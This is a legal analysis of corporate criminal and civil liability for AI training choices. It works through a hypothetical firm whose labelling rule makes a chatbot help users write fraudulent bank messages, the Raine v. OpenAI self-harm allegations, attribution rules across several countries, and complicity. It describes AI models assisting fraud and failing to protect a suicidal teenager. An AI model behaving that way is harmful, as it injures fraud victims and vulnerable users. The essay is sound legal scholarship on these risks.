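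If nobody at Firm F thought about criminal requests, the company is negligent under the Hand formula, and perhaps grossly negligent, because fraud is an obvious use for a machine that writes persuasive messages. OpenAI had also published accounts of rewarding refusals in training by the time Firm F wrote its rule. But recklessness requires consciously disregarding a risk, so Firm F was not reckless and should not owe punitive damages. This gives companies an incentive not to think about crime. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes only part of that incentive, since it applies to people who already believe that a fact is probably true.

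Now suppose an annotator ranks the fake bank message first and asks in the project's chat room whether the company really wants this, but nobody answers. If no manager read the question, Firm F is still only negligent, though its position is worse because it gave annotators a way to raise concerns and then ignored it. If a manager read and understood the question but let the ranking continue, that manager was aware of the risk, and the case for recklessness is strong.

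Silence alone would not make the manager wilfully blind, because failing to answer is not a deliberate step to avoid learning something. If she suspected that the data contained thousands of similar pairs, cancelled the audit that would count them and told staff to stop posting examples, her conduct would be much closer to what Pentalpha did with its lawyer.

In a third version, a lawyer at Firm F proposes a criminal-request exception, explaining that the model will otherwise help with fraud. A manager overrules him because refusals annoy customers. Her awareness of the risk is easy to prove, and her reason is a poor justification for $5 million of expected harm. This is recklessness, and a court might well find conscious disregard too. The analysis changes if she overruled the lawyer because she believed, after checking, that a filter already blocked such requests. In that case she considered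 the risk and tried to deal with it. If the filter turned out to be useless, she might have been negligent in how she checked it, but she didn't consciously disregard the danger.

Finally, suppose that managers track compliance with criminal requests as a measure of success, and a weekly chart shows compliance with fraud requests at 50%, with a target of 90%. The managers know that the model helps with fraud and want it to, so its compliance is their purpose. But they may not want anyone to lose money, and might only want to keep users who would otherwise switch to a rival. Their state of mind about the frauds themselves may therefore be knowledge or recklessness, and complicity law has its own rules about which of these is enough.

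A safety team could keep an identical chart to help reduce the model's compliance with criminal requests, so a prosecutor would need to show that managers wanted compliance to rise. Bonuses tied to the target would show this, as would an instruction to retrain the model after compliance fell.

### Is "always" reckless in itself?

A prosecutor without any of this evidence might argue that the labelling instruction is enough, because anyone who tells annotators that a public chatbot must always comply has consciously disregarded the risk of crime. The argument depends on five premises, each of which is open to objection.

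1. Firm F knew that some users would ask for help with crimes. This is common knowledge in the industry, but recklessness depends on what the people responsible actually had in mind. The author of the rule may have been thinking only about harmless questions. Firm F's order to mark refusals as failures makes this harder to believe, because someone who writes about refusals knows that the model refuses some requests and probably has an idea why. Even so, the author might have had in mind only a model that wouldn't explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

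2. Firm F knew that its rule covered those requests. The words plainly cover them, but the author may not have thought of every case that they cover. The author may also have had no idea how strong the effect would be, since it depended heavily on an engineering setting.

3. The risk was substantial. The Model Penal Code gives no percentage, and a small chance of a grave injury can count. Firm F could reply that 20 injuries among millions of conversations is a tiny rate, and that criminals can find much of the same help elsewhere. The low rate is a weak defence, because Firm F made a single decision that applied to all the conversations. The availability of other help is a better one, at least for crimes as simple as a fake message.

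4. The risk was unjustified. On the Hand figures it was, but those figures assume that no other safeguard was in place. Someone who has read only the rule cannot know that, or exclude a lawful purpose such as internal testing.

5. Going ahead was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Firm F could point to InstructGPT's helpfulness-first rule, but an appeal to industry custom has become weaker since OpenAI began rewarding some refusals.

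If all five premises are true, Firm F was reckless. The word "always" shows only that the rule covered criminal requests. The order to mark refusals as failures is some evidence that its author was aware of such requests. Whether the remaining premises are true depends on how Firm F used the data and what other protections it had, so the instruction is a good reason to investigate but cannot prove recklessness by itself.

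### Knowing that crimes will happen and knowing of a crime

A company with millions of users can be almost certain that some of them will commit crimes without being able to name one. Suppose that Firm F's model has ten million conversations a year, and that one in a million leads to a crime that the model helped with. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such crime is

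1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The chance is 0.0001% for any single conversation. Firm F is practically certain that the crime will happen, but has almost no reason to suspect any particular user.

Read literally, the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge might cover Firm F, since it includes practical certainty about a result. But a maker of kitchen knives is just as certain that someone will use one in a stabbing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US civil law, addresses a similar problem in defining intentional harm. It recommends applying the near-certainty test only when the defendant foresees harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a localised area. Firm F's statistical knowledge would not meet that test. It would satisfy the awareness that recklessness requires, and the dispute would then be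 about whether the risk was substantial and whether it was justified. A knife maker can justify the risk because any useful knife can cut people, whereas Firm F could have had a useful model that refused to write fake bank messages.

OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to throw out a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. If OpenAI could not have known about the plan, that would defeat a claim that it knew of this attack. It would not fully answer a claim that OpenAI carelessly or recklessly trained a model that helps people plan violence, because that claim concerns the general risk.

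A complaint about one user can give a company knowledge of a particular risk. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his ex-girlfriend, who had sued the company a week earlier. By the time she sued, at the latest, OpenAI had notice of an identified man, an identified victim and a specific danger. If it restored his access and he harassed her again, it would have trouble arguing that it knew only of a general risk.

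Wilful blindness doesn't turn knowledge that some users commit crimes into knowledge of a particular crime. Pentalpha strongly suspected one fact about one product. A manager who avoids reading users' conversations, by contrast, may believe that some involve fraud without believing that any particular one probably does. She could be wilfully blind if a colleague tells her that one customer appears to be running a fraud business and she refuses to look at the account.

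### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how lawyers try to establish a higher level of fault. The parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, allege that the company removed a rule requiring refusals. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The case is mainly about self-harm, although the family also cites a California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide.

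Edelson PC, the family's law firm, filed the first version, *Complaint* (2025), on 26 August. It alleged that OpenAI had cut short safety testing to release its GPT-4o model early, and it already described more than carelessness, referring to "deliberate design choices" and Altman's "reckless strategy". Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed two months later, contained the same seven legal claims and a detailed history of how OpenAI's written rules had changed.

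That history starts with a guideline from July 2022. It listed categories of inappropriate content, including self-harm and malicious software, and called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI apparently wrote it for annotators, since it says that "you should still take on a task" but that "the Assistant" should refuse. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guideline with its first Model Spec. On mental health, the Model Spec said that the assistant should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI published a revision that moved self-harm from "disallowed content" to a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

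An unsigned press sheet, *News Alert* (2025), described the amendment as a change "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025), in TIME, attributed that description to the family's lawyers and noted that the change could raise the damages. The family alleges that OpenAI intentionally changed its rules to keep users talking for longer, but not that it wanted Adam to die. For the death, Edelson PC pleads "conscious disregard" and cites section 3294. In Model Penal Code terms, the family alleges purpose in changing the rules and something like recklessness about the death.

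The best evidence of awareness in the amended complaint is a sentence from OpenAI's February 2025 revision. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and gives instructions for self-harm as one example. OpenAI can hardly argue, then, that it never thought of the danger. But the document was meant to manage that danger, so OpenAI can also cite the sentence to show that it was not disregarding the risk.

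The alleged removal is also less clear-cut than the press sheet suggests. The 2022 guideline defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't cover every discussion of suicide. In the amended complaint, the family concedes that the February 2025 text still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and elsewhere describes the Model Spec as requiring refusals of self-harm requests. On that reading, OpenAI replaced a broad refusal rule with a narrower one and an instruction to keep talking. It might have had a good reason, because a flat "I can't answer that" could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. The family argues that the two instructions conflicted in practice and that OpenAI chose them to increase engagement.

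Test results in the amended complaint could support a finding of either negligence or wilful blindness. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in a later test using longer conversations. If OpenAI had run only the single-message test before launch, it may not have known about the weakness, which points to negligence. Proof that staff suspected the weakness and avoided testing longer conversations so as not to confirm it would point to wilful blindness. On the day of the first filing, OpenAI published a statement that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. The statement doesn't establish whether OpenAI knew this while Adam was using the product, which is the relevant period.

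Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger to Adam in particular. OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The same system gave the last image he uploaded a risk score of 0%. The flags show that OpenAI had information about a specific user in danger. Whether a company knows something that its software detected but no employee read depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

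OpenAI filed its defence on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The filing also pleaded "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*, which cites NBC. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

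The claim that the use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with the February 2025 text, in which OpenAI foresaw that its model might give self-harm instructions. The causation argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew. Even a reckless company owes no damages for a death that its conduct did not help to cause. The referrals to help are also relevant to fault, because they are evidence that OpenAI had some working safeguards.

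The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the request and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases, including any further challenges to the pleadings, until a coordination trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the coordinated cases will proceed in San Francisco. The court there has since appointed co-lead counsel, and the proceeding has grown to 19 suits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

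## Whose decisions and knowledge count as the company's

Negligence, recklessness and knowledge describe people, but the defendant in most of these cases is a company. Courts therefore use rules of attribution to determine whose acts and state of mind count as the company's. These rules differ so much between countries that Firm F could be guilty in one and innocent in another on the same facts.

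Suppose a mid-level data manager wrote Firm F's labelling instruction, no executive approved it, and the annotators who applied it worked for the contracting firm. Firm F's liability depends heavily on what these people knew, as two versions of the case show.

In the informed-manager version, the data manager reads an annotator's question about the fake bank message, realises the model will help with fraud and lets the ranking continue. In the scattered-knowledge version, nobody knows the whole danger. The data manager knows her rule has no exception for crime but believes a filter will block criminal requests. An engineer knows the filter misses fraud but has never read the rule. A team leader at the contracting firm knows that thousands of the ranked pairs concern fraud but not how Firm F will use them.

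The table applies only if a person who trained the model alone, aware of the danger, would be committing a crime. That depends on complicity law, since the attribution rules determine only whether the company is guilty too.

| Rule | Informed manager | Scattered knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| US federal criminal law | Firm F is guilty | Guilty only if the court pools what different people knew |
| California's rule on punitive damages | Firm F pays if she was a "managing agent" | Firm F probably doesn't pay |
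| English "directing mind" rule | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK senior-manager rule | Guilty if she was a senior manager | Not guilty |
| French Penal Code | Guilty if she was a "representative" | Not guilty of an intentional offence |
| Canadian Criminal Code | Guilty if she was a "senior officer" | Possibly guilty, but only of a negligence offence |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 12.3 | Probably guilty | Disputed, and the government's guide favours not guilty |
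| Australian Criminal Code, section 12.4 | Possibly guilty, but only of a negligence offence | Possibly guilty, but only of a negligence offence |

### One employee is enough in US federal law

US federal courts use the broadest of these rules. It goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Prosecutors had tried a railroad together with its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to sugar shippers. Civil courts already made companies pay for what their agents did at work, even when the agents acted recklessly or against orders. The Supreme Court held that Congress could make companies criminally liable for their agents' acts too.

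The statute in that case expressly treated an agent's act as the railroad's, but federal courts later extended the principle to statutes without such a provision. They generally ask whether the employee acted within the scope of her job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Firm F's data manager meets both conditions, because writing labelling instructions is her job and she wanted a model that customers would like. Neither her rank nor the lack of executive approval matters. Even a company policy against her conduct might not protect the firm. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a hotel company's conviction even though its purchasing agent had violated instructions by threatening a supplier.

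Critics usually complain that this rule ignores whether the company itself did anything wrong. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, point out that a good company can be liable because of one "bad apple", and that a bad company escapes liability if nobody can find a responsible individual. Many American states have a narrower rule. For most serious offences, the Model Penal Code requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" took part in the crime, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A high managerial agent is someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy.

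### Pooling what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court considered whether knowledge scattered among a company's employees counts as the company's. American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that in one visit, using several cheques each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and could otherwise avoid knowing anything by dividing up their information.

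If a court did the same with Firm F, it would combine the missing exception, the weak filter and the fraudulent pairs. Anyone who knew all three facts would expect the model to help with fraud, but nobody knew all three. Combining what three innocent people knew doesn't establish the conscious disregard that recklessness requires. Even in *Bank of New England*, the pooled facts were not enough to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, so the court relied on other evidence, including signs that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

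Pooling therefore makes more sense when the company is to blame for the gaps between its employees. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review's online edition, takes roughly this position. It notes that courts seldom apply the doctrine and that its soundness is controversial, but supports it where certain of a company's internal regulatory systems have become too weak. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another appeals court refused to let pooled knowledge prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Firm F would cite that case, so a prosecutor would do better to look for an individual who suspected the truth.

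### Managing agents in California

California makes employers pay ordinary compensation for what their employees do at work. Section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages against an employer only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed, authorised or ratified the malicious conduct, or knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others' safety.

In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees whose independent judgment ultimately determines corporate policy. The court held that a manager who ran eight shops with at least 65 employees qualified. A year later, in *Cruz v. HomeBase*, an appeal court described corporate policy as including rules that a company intends its staff to follow consistently over time. A labelling instruction fits this description closely, because its purpose is to make 500 people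 decide the same way.

Firm F's best answer comes from *Roby v. McKesson* (2009), in which the state's Supreme Court limited "corporate policy" to formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. Firm F's instruction affects the behaviour of its main product, but no executive saw it. A court would have to decide whether executives would normally see an instruction that important. If they would, their failure to read this one shouldn't help Firm F. If an executive later learned what the instruction had done and kept using the data, a victim's family could argue that the executive had ratified it, whatever the data manager's rank.

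The claimant may not have to name the senior person responsible. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Company* (2002), a California appeal court said that a company could not hide behind layers of committees, and that a jury could infer malice somewhere among its authorised decision-makers. The US Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because of the size of the award. Even under *Romo*, somebody with authority must have been aware of the danger, which is not the case in the scattered-knowledge version.

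### From the directing mind to the senior manager in the UK

English law long had one of the narrowest rules on who counts as the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the fault was "another person's" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because only people at the top, the company's "directing mind and will", counted as Tesco itself.

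Firm F's data manager is much closer to that shop manager than to a director. Bant and Faugno criticise the rule for working well on small family businesses but badly on large companies, which can do the most harm and spread responsibility most widely. The rule would also work well on a company whose founder personally makes the important decisions. If Elon Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted Grok, as one former employee told The Verge, a court could easily treat that decision as xAI's.

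The Privy Council softened the rule in *Meridian Global Funds v. Securities Commission* (1995) by asking whose knowledge should count under the particular statute. Two investment managers had secretly bought a large stake in a company, and the statute required prompt disclosure. Because the managers had authority to buy the shares, the Privy Council attributed their knowledge to their employer, even though its board did not know about the purchase. Under a statute about how companies train AI models, a court might count the knowledge of the person in charge of training data. It would be harder to argue that Parliament intended that person's knowledge to count under a general criminal statute.

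Parliament has since replaced the old test for most practical purposes. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that, from 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies guilty of economic crimes that their senior managers commit. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every offence. It came into force on 29 June 2026 and, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, applies to offences committed on or after that day. A UK prosecutor could therefore use the senior-manager rule for a fraud in 2025, but would still need to identify a directing mind for a sexual offence committed during the wave of Grok images around the start of 2026.

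A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of a company's activities, or in deciding how to do so, according to the definition quoted by Peninsula, an employment consultancy. *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, points out that actual influence over decisions matters more than job title. If Firm F has one product and the data manager decides how to train it, there is a strong case that she is a senior manager. If she writes one of 40 instructions for a head of data who can overrule her, she probably isn't.

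Hargreaves warns in *Section 250* (2026) that the rule has no reasonable-procedures defence, so a company with a good compliance department is still liable if a senior manager commits a crime within her authority. The rule also covers certain foreign companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But the senior manager has to commit the offence herself, with whatever knowledge or intention it requires, and the Act doesn't combine what several people know to meet that requirement.

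### Canada, France and the European Union

Canada's Criminal Code has separate rules for negligence and for more blameworthy states of mind. Both depend on a "senior officer", someone who has an important role in setting policy or manages an important aspect of the organisation's activities. The definition can include managers well below the executive level. After four workers fell to their deaths from a platform in Toronto in 2009, Metron Construction pleaded guilty to criminal negligence on the basis that its site supervisor was a senior officer.

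For a crime of knowledge or intention, section 22.2 requires that the senior officer, intending at least in part to benefit the organisation, commit the offence, direct other people's work so that they carry it out, or fail to take all reasonable measures to stop an offence she knows about. Firm F's informed manager could meet this requirement by directing others' work, because she controlled what the annotators did.

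Section 22.1, on negligence, comes closer to addressing knowledge scattered among several people. It lets a court treat the acts of several "representatives" as if one person had done them all. The court then asks whether the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could have prevented the offence.

French law attributes an offence to a company if one of its "organs or representatives" committed it on the company's behalf. Organs include the board and the chief executive. An employee can count as a representative if management has formally delegated powers to her. A Paris prosecutor pursuing Firm F would therefore want to see the data manager's delegation as well as her job description.

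European Union regulators can have an easier task. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a company without first blaming an identified person. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, but its management need not have known about the breach. On the same day, in a Lithuanian case about a health app, the court held that a company can be fined for data processing a contractor carries out on its behalf.

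### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further than most countries in treating fault as something an organisation can have. Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. Under it, a company has the required fault if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, an official guide for lawyers, sets out four ways to prove this:

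- The board intentionally, knowingly or recklessly engaged in the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A high managerial agent did so, unless the company proves that it used due diligence to prevent it.
- The company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance".
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

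Corporate culture here means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice". It can exist in just one part of the company, as long as the relevant activity happens there. A labelling instruction is a rule, and Firm F's data team is part of the company. The prosecutor would still have to show that the rule led somebody to break a particular law. The rule told annotators which answer to prefer, which is not in itself a crime, so the prosecutor would have to connect their choices to an offence through the law of complicity or in some other way.

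Under the Code, courts also consider whether the offender reasonably expected a high managerial agent to permit the offence. This allows evidence of unwritten rules. If annotators at Firm F regularly asked about criminal requests and were always told that refusals were failures, a general policy against crime would carry little weight.

Lawyers disagree about whether section 12.3 can make Firm F guilty in the scattered-knowledge version. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that a company's culture can supply the required fault even when no individual has it. The Attorney-General's Department rejects this and gives the example of a construction company with a poor safety culture, where a crane driver carelessly kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, but if a bad culture could also supply intention, nothing would distinguish that manslaughter from murder. The Department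 says at least one person must have acted with the required intention, knowledge or recklessness, though that person can be very junior.

The Department's argument is stronger on the present text, which refers to authorising or permitting an "offence". In 2020 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed, as one of two options, to make clear that no individual need have committed a complete offence. It also proposed to drop the fourth route, because it thought prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a culture did not exist.

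According to Bant and Faugno, no court had decided a case on the culture provisions by January 2024, almost three decades after Parliament passed them. One prosecution went to trial, but the judge stopped it before the jury could consider it, partly because section 12.3 doesn't mention dishonesty. The official guide had argued that the section covers dishonesty anyway. The Law Commission of England and Wales declined to recommend a similar law, citing the lack of successful cases and the vagueness of "culture". Australian judges do regularly consider corporate culture when setting penalties, and regulators consider it when deciding whether a company is fit to hold a licence.

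Section 12.4, on negligence, is much easier to apply when knowledge is spread across employees. A company can be negligent when a court views its conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* identifies inadequate management, control or supervision as evidence of this, along with a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons". Firm F has both problems, since nobody senior reviewed the instruction and nobody told the data manager about the filter. But criminal negligence requires "a great falling short" of reasonable care and a high risk of harm, and section 12.4 applies only to offences for which negligence is enough.

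### Reading a company's intention from its systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company forms and reveals its intentions through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. Under this theory, which she calls "systems intentionality", courts would not need to look for a guilty individual.

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a helper from another company beats the eggs or secretly expects the cake to fail. If pancakes come out instead, the cook may say that someone left out a step by mistake. That explanation becomes hard to believe if pancakes come out every week and the cook never changes the recipe.

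Three parts of the theory matter for Firm F. A company that uses a system always intends the coordinated conduct that the system produces, but does not necessarily intend the results. It knows the system's critical features, meaning those it has to know for the system to work. Its omissions and default settings can be evidence of what it wanted, and Bant would require the company to prove that an apparent choice was a mistake.

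The theory's most important support is the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college sold online courses that the government funded through student loans. It removed two safeguards from its enrolment process, knowing that people might then enrol without understanding what they had signed up for, or remain enrolled in unsuitable courses when the fees fell due. The court unanimously upheld the finding that this was unconscionable conduct under Australian consumer law.

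Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach, writing that corporations "think" and act through systems, and Justice Edelman developed a related approach. Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of the relevant reasoning, while Bant says only that their support is arguable. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published by the University of Melbourne a week after the decision, extended the decision's implications to virtually all corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI. That is a lot to draw from a civil case about one consumer statute. The court also upheld the finding that a senior individual, the college's acting chief executive, was knowingly involved, whereas Firm F has nobody comparable.

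Gordon and Edelman also describe a company's system differently, which could decide Firm F's case. Edelman described a system that a company had built "with the authority of senior persons". Gordon accepted that a system may "develop organically as a practice". No executive approved Firm F's labelling instruction, so it might fall outside Edelman's description but within Gordon's. Bant prefers Gordon's broader version because executives could otherwise protect the company by staying ignorant of what their subordinates were doing.

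In *Ghost in the Machine* (*Australian Law Journal*, volume 100, number 3, 2026), Shane Herbst and Kanaga Dharmananda object that Bant's theory treats companies as knowing things they don't know. They also argue that it could punish responsible companies and that it doesn't explain how to treat legacy systems. The last objection has some force for AI training. Suppose Firm F still uses ranked pairs that a former manager collected three years ago, and nobody who works there now has seen the instruction behind them. Bant could reply that the firm chooses to use the pairs, but nobody there remembers the data set's critical feature.

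Later Australian cases have not settled the matter. In April 2026 a judge in Victoria approved the theory as a way to prove a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026). LSJ's *Federal Court August 2026* (2026) describes *Palmer v Shipton*, which decided that a claimant cannot prove misuse of public office by combining the acts and knowledge of several officials. The two decisions can both be right, because Palmer was suing one official personally, while the claim in *Totoev* was against an organisation.

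### Is a labelling instruction a system?

Bant's theory concerns what a company does, which can differ from what it writes in a document such as a labelling instruction. Firm F's system also includes the quality checks that make annotators follow the rule, the training run that uses their rankings, and any filter on the finished product. Together, these are at least as organised as a college's enrolment process, and they fit Bant's point that an employee's private opinion often doesn't matter. The annotator who thinks the refusal is better but ranks the fake bank message first is carrying out Firm F's intention, not her own.

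The system clearly shows that Firm F intended to build a model that complies with requests, but it is weaker evidence that the firm intended to help with fraud. Knowledge is also difficult to prove, because the training works without anyone at Firm F knowing what proportion of the requests are criminal.

This would change if Firm F tested the model after each round of training, saw compliance with fraud requests rise, and ran the next round with the same instruction. The missing exception would then look less like an oversight and more like the repeated conduct in the example of the cook's weekly pancakes. xAI's decision to drop its rule about skipping sexual material resembles the college's removal of its safeguards, unless xAI replaced the rule with a narrower one.

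The theory also helps with the 377 messages that OpenAI's software flagged in *Raine v. OpenAI*. If no employee read the flags, there is no human knowledge to attribute or pool. Bant's approach would probably treat OpenAI as knowing that its system could flag a user repeatedly without ending the conversation, because the company designed it that way. The claim that OpenAI knew Adam Raine was in danger is harder to support, and Herbst and Dharmananda's objection is strongest against it.

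### When a contractor's work binds the AI company

Firm F's annotators worked for another company, but this gives Firm F only limited protection because Firm F itself wrote the rule, trained the model and released it. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that negligently directs a contractor to do something is also liable for the resulting physical harm as if it had done the work itself. This rule would cover an injury more easily than a fraud victim's financial loss.

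The contractor's independence matters more if the contractor departs from its orders. Suppose Firm F's instruction did make an exception for criminal requests, but the contracting firm told its workers to ignore that exception because checking for crimes slowed them down. American and English courts generally don't make a client pay for an independent contractor's wrongs. In *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who examined its job applicants.

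Courts look at the actual relationship, not just the label in the contract. American courts give particular weight to the client's right to control how the work is done. InstructGPT's developers, who answered annotators' questions themselves, had much more control than a client whose name the annotators never learn. Firm F could also be liable for its own carelessness if it never checked the rankings it received, even if it was not at fault for the contractor's disobedience.

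Criminal and regulatory statutes often reach further. In *United States v. Parfait Powder Puff* (1947), an appeals court upheld a cosmetics company's conviction after its contractor changed an ingredient without telling it. The food and drug law in that case required no guilty knowledge. Canada's Criminal Code expressly includes contractors among an organisation's representatives. Chambers and Partners' *Can related bodies corporate sleep easy* explains that under Australian consumer law, an agent's conduct on a company's behalf counts as the company's if it falls within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The Australian Criminal Code has a similar rule for the physical part of an offence. But a contractor isn't automatically an agent, so Firm F could still dispute whether the contracting firm was acting on its behalf.

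A contractor's knowledge is harder to attribute to the company. American agency law generally treats a client as knowing what its agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's duties. Firm F could argue that the team leader's duty was to get answers ranked, and that the number of fraudulent requests was not material to it. That argument fails if the contract required her to report criminal material. Firm F might therefore prefer a contract that bars annotators from contacting it at all. But if managers suspected what the annotators would report, the ban could be evidence of wilful blindness. In Australia, even without that suspicion, a prosecutor could present the ban as a failure to provide adequate systems for passing on information.

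## Responsibility for crimes that users commit

When a fraudster sends the fake bank message that Firm F's model wrote, he commits the fraud himself. To hold Firm F criminally responsible, a prosecutor would normally rely on complicity, the law that punishes people for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. Complicity usually requires a crime by the user, an act of help or encouragement, and a guilty state of mind in the helper. Training a model to comply can easily count as help. A guilty state of mind is much harder to prove, and the required state of mind varies by country.

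### The user's crime and the company's help

The main US federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2, punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime as if they had committed it. States have similar laws.

A user who asks for the bank message out of curiosity and then deletes it has defrauded nobody, so Firm F cannot be complicit in a fraud. For the same reason, an internal test showing that the model complies with 50% of criminal requests doesn't establish complicity. But the prosecutor doesn't have to convict the user before convicting the firm. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a helper's conviction even on counts where another jury had acquitted the tax official he helped.

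The help can be small. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that helping with one part of a crime is enough, and a persuasive message is a central part of this fraud. The prosecutor also does not have to prove that the fraud would have failed without the model. Firm F's training raised compliance from 5% to 50% (at β = 1), so the untrained model would also have helped in about one in ten of the conversations where the trained model helps with a crime. Firm F could not defend itself by arguing that any given fraud might be one of those.

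Identifying which human act counts as the help is more difficult. Nobody at Firm F saw the request for the bank message or chose to answer it. People there had written the rule, trained the model and released it months earlier, then kept it running. Since the guilty state of mind normally has to accompany the act, the prosecutor would need to show what someone at Firm F knew and wanted while doing one of these things. Keeping the model running is often the easiest act to use, because managers may have received complaints and test results by then.

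Firm F might also argue that it merely left out an exception, since courts are reluctant to treat a failure to prevent crime as help. That would be fair if its instructions hadn't mentioned refusals, but telling annotators to mark refusals as failures is an act, not an omission.

### What American courts mean by intent

In *Rosemond*, the Court required an act done "with the intent of facilitating the offense's commission". The intent must cover the whole crime, so someone who helps with a drug deal is not an accomplice to an armed drug deal unless he knew about the gun early enough to walk away. A person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing what it involves, has the necessary intent. The Court left open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the criminal will use the gun. A manager at Firm F who knows that the model helps with fraud, but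 cares only about keeping customers, is in a similar position.

Later decisions favour sellers who don't know which of their customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of one of the 39 people killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had no close connection to the attack. It described the core of aiding and abetting as taking part in a wrong to help it succeed.

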